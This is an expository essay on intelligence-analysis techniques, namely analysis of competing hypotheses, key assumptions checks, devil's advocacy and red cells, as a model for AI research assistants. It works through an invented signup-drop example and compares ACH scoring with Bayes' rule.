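# Structured analytic techniques from intelligence analysis as a design model for AI research assistants

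## What structured analytic techniques are and which errors they target

A structured analytic technique is a set procedure that makes an analyst write down hypotheses, evidence or assumptions so that other people can inspect and challenge them. Intelligence agencies in the United States, Britain and elsewhere teach these procedures to staff who must use incomplete and sometimes deliberately false reports to judge what a foreign government intends or who carried out an attack. Software developers have recently begun to include the same procedures in the instructions they give to language models. Both groups hope a fixed procedure will keep the analyst, human or AI, from settling on an early answer and then defending it.

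In the best-known technique, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the analyst draws a matrix with possible explanations along one side and items of evidence along the other, rates each item against every explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. An analyst who works by intuition leaves no such record, so nobody can tell afterwards which report most influenced the conclusion or when a rival explanation was dropped.

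*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, defines the techniques as procedures that make analysis "conscious and transparent" and thereby lower the chance of errors from cognitive biases. But a matrix can clearly record a bad judgment, so transparency doesn't guarantee fewer errors. Kristian Gustafson, an intelligence scholar at Brunel University who has advised the British government, defends the techniques mainly for their transparency. In an essay for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish policy institute, he argued that critics who look for gains in accuracy misunderstand the purpose, because showing an assessment's assumptions lets a commander question it and a reviewer learn from it later. This is a fair point, but a record helps only if it shows how the analyst really reached the judgment,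 and people can fill in a form after they have made up their minds. Gustafson also holds that the discipline lowers the risk of catastrophic misjudgment, which would need to be supported by evidence that the techniques reduce errors.

### The three families

*A Tradecraft Primer* (CIA, 2009), the US government's standard handbook on structured analytic techniques, was written by an unnamed analyst in the agency's Directorate of Intelligence. It opens with what the profession calls the mind-set problem, which is that the world is complicated, information is patchy, and the human mind has limits. The handbook groups its techniques into three families by purpose.

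Diagnostic techniques, such as ACH and the key assumptions check, make assumptions and arguments explicit. In a key assumptions check, the analyst lists what a judgment takes for granted and asks how each assumption could be wrong. An analyst who expects a president to survive a wave of protests may discover that the whole forecast depends on an unwritten belief that the army will obey orders.

Contrarian techniques challenge a prevailing view. In devil's advocacy, a manager assigns someone to build the strongest case against that view, whether or not the person believes the case.

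Analysts use imaginative techniques to find perspectives and scenarios that nobody has yet considered. In red team analysis, for example, they try to reason as a foreign leader would, from that leader's information, habits and fears. The handbook uses "red team" for people who think like the adversary, but in a 2004 law Congress treated "red-team analysis" as the common name for any alternative analysis of intelligence conclusions. A "red cell" is a separate team that does either job.

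The families of techniques target different errors, so it makes little sense to ask whether structured techniques succeed or fail as a group. Brainstorming, for example, can add a missing hypothesis, but it does not stop an analyst from misjudging the evidence for the hypotheses already on the list.

### From Heuer's articles to official standards

The techniques go back largely to Richards Heuer, who wrote a series of articles for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects and updates them. According to its preface, Heuer read the psychological literature on how people judge from incomplete and ambiguous information, picked the experiments that seemed most relevant to intelligence work, and translated them into language analysts could use. Heuer expected some psychologists to complain of oversimplification. A larger problem is that the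 experiments showed that people make certain errors, but did not test the procedures that former intelligence officers later devised to prevent them. For example, evidence that people anchor on a first impression does not show that using a matrix prevents this.

Two failures made these optional aids a standard part of training. Al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001 took US agencies by surprise. In October 2002 the same agencies jointly judged that Iraq had weapons programmes, which nobody found after the invasion. A government commission later blamed analysts who were "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions", as quoted in a RAND study of how analysts work.

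Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which also created the post of Director of National Intelligence to oversee the agencies. Section 1017 gave the Director 180 days to set up a process for agencies to conduct, "as appropriate", alternative analysis of their own conclusions. Section 1019 required the Director to assign someone to review finished reports and check, among other things, whether analysts had kept the underlying intelligence apart from their assumptions. Neither section names a structured technique, although writers sometimes state that the Act made such techniques compulsory.

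The Director's office (ODNI) set out its expectations in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. The directive contains five broad standards, the last of which is divided into nine tradecraft standards. Analysts must state any assumption an argument depends on and explain what would follow if it proved wrong. They must also assess plausible alternative hypotheses. The directive requires them to use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias" but again lists no approved techniques, so an analyst could meet this requirement with a full ACH matrix or with two well-argued paragraphs.

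It is hard to judge reliably whether a report meets these standards. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) gave fifteen humanities postgraduates with experience of marking university essays two hours of training, then had them score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems using a guide based on the directive. A single rater's scores were unreliable, because another rater would often have scored the same report differently. The reliability of group averages was good to excellent, and the paper recommends using at least three raters. Agency reviewers might agree with one another more than these postgraduates did, but one reviewer's verdict that an analysis is "rigorous" is weak evidence, and the same doubt applies to any study that uses one judge to score analysts' reasoning.

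By the mid-2010s, the techniques had spread widely. Artner and colleagues report that the Defense Intelligence Agency was training every new analyst in four of them, and that Marine Corps intelligence had worked with RAND on a set of 28 structured methods for the battlefield. They also report that the agencies had made little effort to find out whether any of this improved analysis. A 2022 provision in the U.S. Code, which Congress amended in December 2025, concerns annual training in the broader standards.

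### Four errors

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to an early value, lead or explanation, whatever its merit. For example, a buyer might offer $8,000 for a used car listed at $9,000, but only $6,000 for the same car with no listed price. In intelligence work, the anchor is more often a story than a number. It is typically the first important report on a topic, and later revisions seldom differ much from it.

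Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence that fits a hypothesis one already favours, or to give that evidence more weight. For example, a man who thinks his neighbour is rude notices every time she slams a door but forgets the morning she carried in his parcels.

Order effects arise when the same evidence leads to a different judgment because it came in a different sequence. A diner reads two glowing reviews and then a scathing one and books a table, but would have gone elsewhere after meeting the scathing one first. Probability theory supplies a plain benchmark for this error. Write P(H | E1, E2) for the probability of a hypothesis H given two items of evidence. Then

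P(H | E1, E2) = P(H | E2, E1),

so unless the sequence itself carries information, the final belief should not depend on it. Order effects can run in either direction. Sometimes early items weigh too much, which looks like anchoring, and sometimes the latest item does, which is closer to the opposite.

Premature convergence is settling on one explanation before properly testing the alternatives. For example, a driver whose car will not start buys a new battery without checking the fuel gauge. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) describes how team members converge on one hypothesis, or a small set, and then look for supporting data or interpret existing data in its favour, when they should be looking for data that might disprove it. In that account, premature convergence comes first and confirmation bias then sustains it.

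The errors often overlap like this, but researchers measure them in different ways. To measure anchoring, they show two groups different starting values and compare their final estimates. Suppose one group of buyers sees the car at $9,000 and another sees it at $5,000, and their average offers are $7,800 and $5,800. The offers differ by $2,000, half the $4,000 difference in starting prices. To test for order effects, researchers show people the same evidence in different orders. For confirmation bias, they may record which items people ask to see, or check whether people rate an ambiguous item differently depending on the hypothesis they favour. For premature convergence, they may count how many explanations people examined before committing to one.

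A result on one of these measures therefore can't be assumed to hold for the others. An ACH matrix might well correct how people weigh the evidence they have but do nothing about evidence nobody collected. None of these measures captures accuracy, since a judgment can stay the same whatever order the evidence comes in and still be wrong.

An early lead may also be right, though advocates of the techniques mention this less often. An experienced analyst often thinks of an explanation first because it is the most probable, and keeping it is then not an error. A procedure that weakened every early belief would do harm whenever the belief was true. A fair test of the techniques therefore has to include cases where the first lead is right as well as cases where it misleads.

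### What an AI research assistant does

An AI research assistant is a language model that plans searches, reads sources and reports a conclusion over many steps. Suppose a user asks why infections at a city hospital rose last year. The model typically starts with a plan, perhaps a few sub-questions. It sends a query to a search engine, receives a list of titles and short extracts, and reads some of the pages. It takes notes or keeps the pages in its context, the text it takes as input each time it produces more words. It uses that text to write the next query. The model may repeat this loop dozens of times, with calculations or code in between, until it judges that it has enough material or reaches a limit on time or cost. Then it drafts a report and lists its sources.

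Suppose the first page the model opens blames a new cleaning contractor. Its next query will probably contain the contractor's name, and because a search engine returns pages that match the words in the query, evidence about the contractor accumulates even if the model weighs each page fairly. But the hospital might simply have begun to test more patients. If the model gave that possibility one line in its notes, the line may disappear when the notes grow too long and the system replaces them with a summary. The model can then recover it only if it happens to search for it again. The model may also stop searching once the contractor explanation seems coherent. Or it may consider the change in testing seriously but leave it out of the final report, so the reader never learns that there was another possible explanation.

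At these points, an early lead could bias the rest of the work, though experiments are needed to show whether current models actually go wrong there. The mechanism suggests one remedy, which is for a developer to start a fresh copy of the model that has never seen the page about the contractor. Managers of human analysts have no equivalent, because they cannot make an analyst forget the first report.

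People who rely on such tools may not notice at once that an early lead has come to dominate the work. *Judgment Under tempo*, a 2026 essay by Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that platforms that reward speed and readability can gradually erode an analyst's restraint, and that the damage rarely appears as an immediate mistake. This is an argument about professional practice, not a measurement, but it fits the hospital case, where the finished report would read well.

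The remaining questions are whether structured analytic techniques reduce these errors in people and whether they reduce them in language models. Answering the first does not settle the second. Heuer based his case for the techniques on experiments with human subjects, and a model that learned from human writing may share their errors or have different ones. Nearly everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed brought up the complaint that the techniques take too much time, whereas a language model can fill in a forty-row matrix in about a minute. A technique that fails in an office because busy people do it carelessly could therefore still work for a model. But a technique that helps people by slowing them down might do nothing for a model, which produces the matrix as fluently as any other text.

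## How the three main techniques are carried out

Heuer laid out analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) as eight steps in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of the 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. The steps are meant to counter what decision analysts call satisficing, the habit of picking the answer that looks most likely, checking whether the evidence fits it, and stopping if it does. Often the same evidence fits several other answers equally well, and the analyst never finds out. Most people can't hold three to seven explanations in mind while judging each new report against all of them, so in ACH analysts do this on paper.

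In an invented example, signups to an online service fall sharply in the same week that the company launches a new signup form. The first manager to see the figures blames the form. The manager may well be right, but an early explanation like this can keep investigators from considering others.

### The eight steps of ACH

The analyst starts by listing the hypotheses, ideally with colleagues from different backgrounds, because people tend to miss possibilities. The group collects every idea before it judges any of them. Suppose the signup team lists three: a fault in the new form (H1), a competitor's price cut (H2) and a seasonal dip (H3). This step guards against premature convergence and against leaving the right answer off the list. There is no correct number, though Heuer suggests grouping some hypotheses together if there are more than seven.

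At this stage Heuer wants analysts to drop only the hypotheses that evidence contradicts and to keep those that merely lack support. His example is India's 1998 nuclear tests. US agencies had reported no indication that India would test soon, but India had good reason to hide its preparations, so the lack of signs was weak evidence. Heuer argues that with ACH, analysts would certainly have listed a concealed test among their hypotheses. He made this claim after the tests, so it may reflect hindsight bias, which the same book covers in another chapter.

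In the second step, the analyst lists the evidence, including assumptions and expected events that did not happen. For each hypothesis, the analyst asks what they should expect to see, or not see, if it were true. The steps an enemy has not taken to prepare an attack can matter more than the ones it has. In the signup case, if customers are leaving for a cheaper rival, some existing customers should be cancelling too, so the analyst should check whether they are. This step keeps the analyst from considering only what people happened to report. Heuer counts the analyst's own assumptions as evidence because a strong preconception can otherwise determine the conclusion without being written down.

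The signup team lists four items:

- E1: the fall began the day the form went live.
- E2: visits to the signup page held steady.
- E3: the fall is steeper on phones, where the new form differs most from the old one.
- E4: signups also fell in a region that still has the old form and where the competitor does not operate.

The third step, which Heuer considers perhaps the most important, is to fill in the matrix. The analyst takes one item of evidence at a time and works along its row, asking how well it fits each hypothesis. A high temperature helps a doctor see that a patient is ill but is little help in choosing between illnesses, since so many of them cause fever. An analyst who considers one hypothesis at a time will count such evidence as support for that hypothesis. Working along the rows exposes this mistake and so guards against confirmation bias. Heuer's example matrix, which uses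 invented evidence, concerns whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein doesn't help choose between the hypotheses, because he might have promised or denied retaliation whatever the plan was. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic evidence, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning something.

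Heuer leaves the notation to the analyst, who can use pluses and minuses or letters for consistent, inconsistent and not applicable. Later versions of ACH use a scale from −2 (highly inconsistent) through 0 (neutral or not applicable) to +2 (highly consistent). The signup team fills in its matrix like this:

| Evidence | H1: faulty form | H2: competitor's price cut | H3: seasonal dip |
|---|---|---|---|
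| E1: fall began the day the form went live | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| E2: visits to the signup page held steady | +2 | 0 | −1 |
| E3: fall is steeper on phones | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| E4: fall in a region with the old form and no competitor | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| **Inconsistency score** | **2** | **1** | **2** |

A broken form explains the first three items very well. People still arrive at the page, then give up, and phone users give up most. It can't explain E4, because nobody in that region saw the new form. The competitor could have cut its price in any week, and people comparing prices may still visit the page, so the first three items get 0 under H2. E4 counts only mildly against H2, since people in the region may have read about the lower price and decided to wait. A seasonal dip should build gradually and also reduce visits, so it gets −1 on E1 and E2. It gets 0 on E4 because the team doesn't know whether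 that region has the same slow months.

These ratings are judgments, and another analyst could reasonably move several of them by a point. Heuer also describes a version in which the analyst writes in each cell the probability of seeing the item if the hypothesis were true. This is more exact than judging whether the two are "consistent", a word Heuer doesn't define in the chapter.

Next the analyst refines the matrix. Suppose the team had also listed a drop in revenue from new customers. All three hypotheses predict it, so the team deletes the row and keeps the item on a separate list. The analyst may also reword a hypothesis, merge two that no evidence separates, or add one. E4 fits neither the form hypothesis nor the competitor hypothesis, so the team might add the hypothesis that the software that counts signups is faulty. Suppose the team adds it, finds that the counter works, and removes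 it again. Heuer also tells analysts to look for anything that influences them but is missing from the matrix, and to add it. This step is meant to prevent conclusions that depend on evidence that doesn't separate the hypotheses, or on considerations that nobody wrote down.

Only in the fifth step does the analyst read down the columns, and the aim is then to disprove hypotheses. However much evidence fits a hypothesis, the same evidence may fit another, whereas a single item that clearly contradicts it may be enough to reject it. This step, too, targets confirmation bias. In the scored version, the analyst adds up the negative ratings in each column, ignores the positive ones, and gets the inconsistency score:

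- H1: 0 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 2
- H2: 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1
- H3: 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2

ACH ranks the competitor's price cut first because it has the lowest score, even though nothing in the matrix supports that explanation. The form ties for last despite having three strong positives. Judging whether such a ranking is sound requires probability theory.

Heuer treated the count of minuses as only a rough ranking and wrote, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." In his view, analysts who disagree with the result must have left out some factor that influences them, and should go back and add it. This is sensible advice, but a manager who is sure about the form can keep adding considerations until the form comes out ahead, and the finished matrix will look just as rigorous. The additions stay visible, though, so a colleague can question them.

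The sixth step is a sensitivity test, in which the analyst asks how the conclusion would change if a critical item were wrong, misleading or open to another reading. If the team removes E4, H1 and H2 tie at 0 while H3 stays at 2, so the competitor's lead depends on a single row. If it removes E1 or E2 instead, H2 ties with H3 at 1. Removing E3 changes no scores, because no hypothesis has a negative rating on it.

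The team now knows to check E4 at its source. The region may have received the new form after all, or it may have too few signups for a fall to mean much. If it normally gets forty a week, a drop to thirty-three could easily be chance. An intelligence analyst would also ask whether an adversary planted the evidence. Heuer claims that wrong analyses often rest on a key assumption nobody challenged, and that ACH helps analysts find the few assumptions worth checking.

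In the seventh step the analyst reports how likely all the hypotheses are, to keep the decision maker from being overconfident. Heuer points out that "probably true" could mean anything from a 55 to an 85 percent chance, so a reader who acts on it has a 15 to 45 percent chance of being wrong. In the signups example, the analyst would tell the company that the price cut has the least evidence against it, that this depends on one region's figures, and that a faulty form remains a real possibility. Analysts resist writing this way because it makes reports longer and less persuasive, and because a reader may seize on one of the rejected alternatives.

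Finally, the analyst lists future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong. If the competitor's price is the cause, signups should stay low while the offer lasts, so a full recovery before it ends would count against H2. Writing this down in advance makes it harder for the team to explain away a recovery.

Heuer concedes that ACH cannot guarantee a correct answer, but he says it improves the odds and calls it a proven process. The chapter cites no test of these claims. Experiments are needed to show whether people follow the steps and benefit from doing so. Heuer also thinks practised analysts can absorb the basic ideas and save the full procedure for highly controversial issues, so two people who both "use ACH" may be doing quite different things.

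Official instructions also differ. The *Red Team Handbook* (2012), a US Army teaching manual from the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, recommends a small team whose members can challenge one another's ratings, and allows a day or less for loading existing information into a matrix. It tells analysts to tally both the consistent and the inconsistent items to find the strongest and weakest explanations. In the signups example, the form has three items for and one against, the competitor has none for and one against, and the season has none for and two against. Many readers of that tally would pick the form. The manual has no rule for combining the two counts, so the same ratings can lead a team to blame the form under one set of official instructions and the competitor under another.

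The procedure also needs a suitable problem. Fishbein and Treverton (2004) argue in *Making Sense of Transnational Threats*, a CIA paper, that formal analysis suits bounded problems, which have a limited range of outcomes to compare. Terrorist networks and other fast-changing targets may have too many possible causes, and too little reliable data to disprove any of them. Falling signups are a bounded problem because a team can list most of the likely causes in an afternoon.

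### The key assumptions check

A key assumptions check is quicker than ACH, at an hour or two, and starts from a judgment that already exists. In the version that the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies teaches, it has four steps:

1. Write down the current judgment where everyone can see it.
2. Write down every premise, stated or unstated, that people accept as true and that the judgment needs.
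3. Challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it holds under all conditions.
4. Cut the list to the premises the judgment can't do without, and note what information or circumstances would undermine them.

The manual adds prompts, such as whether an assumption was true in the past but is less so now, and whether the judgment would change if the assumption proved wrong. It recommends running the check at the start of a project and again before anyone finalises the conclusion. The check is meant to catch premises that people hold unconsciously and so almost never examine. The second step is therefore the hard one, because a group that shares a blind spot can complete all four steps and still miss it. The online guide *Key Assumptions Check* describes a later version, taken from a 2015 text by Beebe and Pherson, that partly deals with this by bringing in outsiders. The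 group then sorts the assumptions into supported, uncertain and unsupported.

Suppose the signup team runs the check on the result of its matrix, that the competitor's price cut caused the fall. It writes down three assumptions:

- The region in E4 kept the old form all week. The release log confirms this, so the team marks it as supported.
- The competitor's offer had little effect in that region. The team marks this as uncertain, because people there may have seen the advertisements.
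- A single cause explains the fall everywhere. The team has no evidence for this, and until now nobody had noticed that they were assuming it.

The third assumption could change the result, because E4 counts against the form only if signups in that region fell for the same reason as signups elsewhere. If the region had its own payment failure that week, for example, the form could still explain the fall everywhere else. The team would then have to remove E4 from the matrix, and H1 and H2 would be tied again. The sensitivity test had already identified E4 as the row to recheck, but a team could have confirmed every fact in that row and still missed this problem, because it lies in how the team interpreted those facts.

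### Devil's advocacy and red cells

In the late sixteenth century, Pope Sixtus V created an office whose holder had to document every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) describes how CIA director William Colby tried to introduce something similar to American intelligence after the agencies failed to foresee that war.

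*Devil's Advocacy*, an online summary of the method, lists what the advocate does:

1. Set out the prevailing judgment, with its key assumptions and supporting evidence.
2. Pick one or more assumptions, stated or not, that look most open to challenge.
3. Review the information for doubtful validity, possible deception and major gaps.
4. Highlight the evidence that contradicts the judgment.

The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies has a blunter version, in which the advocate states the opposite of the prevailing view and tries to prove it. The advocate first rechecks the original evidence, especially items that people ignored, and then searches for new evidence. Both versions are meant to counter confirmation bias and conclusions that a group reached too early. In the signups example, if the team now blames the competitor, the advocate would argue that a broken form caused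 the drop. A broken form would produce three of the four items of evidence, and the fourth counts against this explanation only if signups fell for the same reason in every region.

Managers also have to decide when to appoint an advocate. A 1975 proposal to Colby limited the role to papers that were unusually significant, plainly controversial, or likely to do serious harm if wrong, and gave it to a senior officer who would follow the paper from start to finish. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it. Some officials had objected that the role is artificial because everyone knows the advocate is acting a part, and that this pushes the advocate towards ever more extreme positions. Another asked what a policymaker could do with a contrary view that the agency had no reason to believe.

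The first difference between a red cell and a devil's advocate is their standpoint. According to Fishbein and Treverton, the advocate argues from the available evidence, while red team members try to think or act like the adversary. If the forecast concerns a foreign president, an advocate disputes it as an analyst would, using the reports on file, while a red team member asks what the president's family and allies expect.

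The other difference is independence, since a red cell is a separate team, while one colleague can do devil's advocacy. The UK Resilience Academy, a government training body, uses a Ministry of Defence definition of red teaming as the "independent application" of structured, creative and critical thinking techniques. That definition covers any outside challenge, with or without role-play. The CIA's Red Cell has this broader job. George Tenet, then the director, set it up within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Clement, a former senior manager of CIA analysis, recalled in 2021 that it consisted mainly of the agency's own analysts and that its work spread from terrorist threats to most regions and topics. Its original instructions, as Marchio quotes them, were to write papers "intended to provoke thought rather than to provide authoritative assessment."

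For the role-playing kind, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies gives this procedure:

1. Assemble people who know the adversary's personality, style of thinking and surroundings, preferably including some who have lived in the culture, and separate them from the regular analysis.
2. Have them react to events as the adversary would.
3. Have them write the questions the adversary would ask, in the first person, such as "What would be my personal concerns?"
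4. Have them draft papers in which the adversary makes specific decisions, often as memos to or from the leader.

These papers carry no caveats and are seldom cleared with other experts. They are meant to counter mirror-imaging, the assumption that a foreign leader will see a situation as the analyst does. Mirror-imaging differs from anchoring because an analyst can make this mistake without having settled on a first answer. Telling people to pretend does not correct the error, because the method depends on what they know about the adversary. According to the manual, analysts can never fully escape their own experience.

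In the signup case, three people from another department play the competitor's pricing team. They ask which customers they want and where they would reach them. They decide they would advertise the lower price on search engines and comparison sites, to reach people before they opened the other company's signup page. Visits to that page should then have fallen, but they held steady (E2). The red cell therefore proposes changing the competitor's rating on E2 from 0 to −1.

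With that change, all three hypotheses tie at 2. If the team also removes E4, because it no longer trusts the single-cause assumption, the form scores 0, the competitor 1 and the season 2, and the manager's first guess ranks first again. The new rating is only an inference by people playing a role, so the team should check where the competitor really advertised before accepting it. Better still, it could show the old form to a random half of its visitors for a week. That half should sign up at a higher rate than the other if the form is the cause, and at about the same rate if the cause is the competitor's price or the season.

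## Whether the scoring in ACH agrees with probability theory

Critics judge a ranking like the one in the signup case, which put the price cut ahead of the faulty form, by comparing it with what probability theory gives for the same evidence. Norton (2011), a philosopher of science, offers a reason for using this standard, which is that people who form and update their beliefs by the rules of probability won't contradict themselves, however much evidence they have. Another philosopher, Eagle (2023), treats the overall support for a hypothesis as its probability given the total evidence. The inconsistency score leaves out every positive rating, so it uses only part of the evidence.

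### Bayes' rule applied to the signups

Bayes' rule is the part of probability theory that deals with new evidence, and it needs two kinds of input. A prior probability is how probable a hypothesis is before the analyst considers the evidence at hand. A likelihood is how probable an item of evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. To get the updated probability of a hypothesis, called the posterior, the analyst multiplies its prior by its likelihood, then divides by the sum of these products for all the hypotheses, so that the results add up to 100 percent. For the first of three hypotheses and evidence E:

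P(H1 | E) = P(H1) × P(E | H1) / [P(H1) × P(E | H1) + P(H2) × P(E | H2) + P(H3) × P(E | H3)]

When several items of evidence are independent, the analyst multiplies their likelihoods. Suppose the signup team replaces its ratings with likelihoods. It estimates, for instance, that if the form were faulty, the probability that signups would start to fall on the day it went live would be 0.9.

| | H1: faulty form | H2: competitor's price cut | H3: seasonal dip |
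|---|---|---|---|
| E1: fall began the day the form went live | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| E2: visits to the signup page held steady | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| E3: fall is steeper on phones | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| E4: fall in a region with the old form and no competitor | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Product of the four | 0.0729 | 0.0192 | 0.0100 |
| **Posterior with equal priors** | **71%** | **19%** | **10%** |
| **Posterior with priors of 10%, 60% and 30%** | **33%** | **53%** | **14%** |

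With equal priors, each hypothesis's posterior is its product divided by the total of 0.1021. The form is nearly four times as probable as the price cut, which ACH had ranked first.

E4 counts against the form. It is three times as probable under the price cut, so it reduces the form's odds against the price cut to a third. But E1, E2 and E3 are each 2.25 times as probable under the form, so together they multiply those odds by about 11.4. The ACH score includes the effect of E4 but not the effect of the other three.

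Equal priors are an assumption too. Suppose the company's records show that a faulty form caused one of its ten earlier falls in signups, a competitor's price cut caused six, and the season caused three. With these priors the price cut leads, as it did in ACH, but the reason is not in the matrix. The four items still favour the form over the price cut by nearly four to one, but the records favour the price cut by six to one. The team should also ask whether the records describe a similar situation. If the company launched no new forms in the weeks of those falls, the records are little help in estimating how often a new form goes wrong, and a 10 percent prior for the form is too low.

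The likelihoods are just as open to argument. The competitor could have cut its price on any day, so 0.4 is a generous figure for E1 under H2. If that figure is 0.1 instead, the form's posterior with equal priors rises to 83 percent. An analyst more sympathetic to the price cut might give it 0.6 on each of E1, E2 and E3, which leaves the form barely ahead, at 49 percent to 44. Bayes' rule combines the team's judgments correctly, but it doesn't test whether those judgments are any good.

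### When the evidence is not independent

Multiplying the likelihoods is legitimate only if the items are independent given each hypothesis. If the team supposes that the form is faulty, learning E1 must not change how probable E3 is, and the same must hold if it supposes a price cut or a seasonal dip. The general rule for two items is

P(E1, E3 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E3 | E1, H),

where the last term is the probability of E3 given both the hypothesis and E1.

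Suppose that under all three hypotheses, a fall in signups on launch day is always largest on phones. Then that last term is 1 in every column, and E3 adds nothing to E1. With equal priors, the form's posterior drops from 71 percent to 54. If E2 adds nothing either, the form's large lead came from counting one fact three times. With only E1 and E4 counted, the posteriors are 29 percent for the form, 39 for the price cut and 32 for the season.

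ACH has the same weakness. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) points out that ACH's instructions don't tell analysts how to divide evidence into items or what to do with items that overlap. It cites an experiment in which people using ACH tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were separate sources, and did so even more when the experimenters made the overlap obvious.

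A team can change an ACH ranking just by splitting its evidence differently. If the region in E4 contains two towns and the team gives each its own row, the form's score rises from 2 to 4 and the price cut's from 1 to 2. The price cut then ties with the seasonal dip.

### The objections

David Mandel, a defence scientist who studies human judgment, and several colleagues have criticised ACH in a series of papers. One of their objections is that the score discards supporting evidence. The signup case shows why this matters: support for one hypothesis is also evidence against its rivals. If a rival predicted an item much better, a hypothesis becomes less likely relative to that rival, even if its own score for the item is a neutral-looking 0.

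They also object that ACH does nothing to make analysts consider priors. Abram Demski makes the same complaint in *Bayes’ Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, an online essay that is otherwise favourable to Heuer. In a sample grid, Demski had to enter the prior as if it were another item of evidence. This workaround is sound, because a row reading "of ten earlier falls, one came from a form, six from price cuts and three from the season", with likelihoods of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, has the same effect as the unequal priors in the table. ACH allows such a row, but none of its eight steps prompts analysts to look up how often each explanation has been true before.

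Another problem is that ACH does not define "consistency". According to Karvetski and Mandel, some analysts may take it to mean the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, others the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, and others a general sense that the two match. These can differ greatly. Pope and Jøsang (2005), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, retell an example from the MITRE researchers Stech and Elsässer, in which sensors detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. Uranium enrichment would explain the gas, so an analyst concludes that the country probably has an enrichment programme. But oil companies also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks.

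To illustrate the size of the mistake, suppose the prior for an enrichment programme is 10 percent, and the chance of detecting krypton is 0.9 with a programme and 0.6 without one. The posterior is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14 percent. If krypton had no other common use and the chance of detecting it without a programme were 0.05, the posterior would be 67 percent. An analyst who rates only how well krypton fits enrichment would enter +2 in both cases. A full ACH matrix partly protects against this because the analyst must also rate krypton against "no enrichment programme". The protection fails if the analyst doesn't know about the pipelines or reads "consistent" the wrong way round.

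The last objection is to the philosophy behind the scoring. Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, quotes Randolph Pherson, Heuer's later co-author, as calling ACH an application of Karl Popper's philosophy of science. Popper held that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. For example, one black swan refutes "All swans are white," but no number of white swans can prove it. Mandel and colleagues reply that this asymmetry applies to universal laws. Most intelligence questions concern a particular event or country, and a single item of evidence rarely rules an answer out.

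In the signup case, E4 has a 10 percent chance of occurring if the form is faulty. Observing E4 therefore doesn't rule out a faulty form, and the probability of that hypothesis still came out at 71 percent with equal priors. Popper's argument is "if the theory is true we will see O; we don't see O; so the theory is false", and it stops working once "will" becomes "will probably". An unlikely observation counts against a hypothesis only to the extent that some rival hypothesis makes it more likely.

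Niemoczynski adds that a hypothesis may have the least evidence against it simply because nobody has looked. This fits the price cut, since the team never entered any cancellation figures in its matrix. Heuer's second step calls for looking for such evidence, so the team is as much at fault as the method. But the scoring favors untested hypotheses because their scores stay low.

### What the method gets right

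Heuer's reasons for focusing on disconfirming evidence are better than the Popperian label suggests. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* he argues that anyone can make a long list of evidence that fits almost any reasonable hypothesis, so a long list means little. Evidence that clearly conflicts with a reasonable hypothesis is hard to find and therefore valuable. A rule that ignores supporting evidence might also help correct confirmation bias.

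Much of this scoring agrees with Bayes' rule. An item that is equally probable under every hypothesis changes nothing, even if it fits the favoured hypothesis well. A strong enough contradiction can also outweigh any amount of support. Suppose the region in E4 could hardly have lost signups because of the form, so that the likelihood of E4 under the form hypothesis was 0.001 instead of 0.1. With equal priors and E1, E2 and E3 unchanged, the posterior for the form hypothesis would fall from 71 percent to about 2 percent.

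A score made up entirely of penalties is also sound in principle. A likelihood can never exceed 1, so the analyst can penalize each hypothesis for how far its likelihood falls below 1. Let the penalty be the number of times 1 must be halved to reach the likelihood, so that 0.5 gets one point and 0.25 gets two. Adding these penalties is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods. The totals are 3.8 for the form, 5.7 for the price cut and 6.6 for the seasonal dip. Ranking them from lowest to highest gives the same order as Bayes' rule with equal priors. ACH goes wrong by giving no penalty for a middling likelihood. The price cut should get about 1.3 points on each of E1, E2 and E3, but the matrix gives it none.

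Heuer would probably answer that the count was only meant as a rough guide. This protects the method from the charge that it forces wrong answers, but it leaves the analyst with no rule for the hard part, which is weighing three good predictions against one bad one.

The better defence of ACH rests on its other steps. Demski points out that Bayes' rule requires comparing alternatives. Its denominator includes every hypothesis, so nobody can work out the probability of one without saying how well the others predict the evidence. For example, the hypothesis "the form is not faulty" predicts nothing in particular until someone says what else might have happened. According to Demski, Heuer found that analysts who were asked to state their assumptions insisted that their conclusions came straight from the data, but they began to notice their assumptions when they compared their conclusions with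 other possibilities.

This advantage has a limit that also applies to Bayes' rule. The 71 percent for the form assumes that one of the three listed explanations is true. A cautious team would like to add "something else" as a fourth explanation, but it would then have to decide how probable E1 to E4 are under a cause it can't name.

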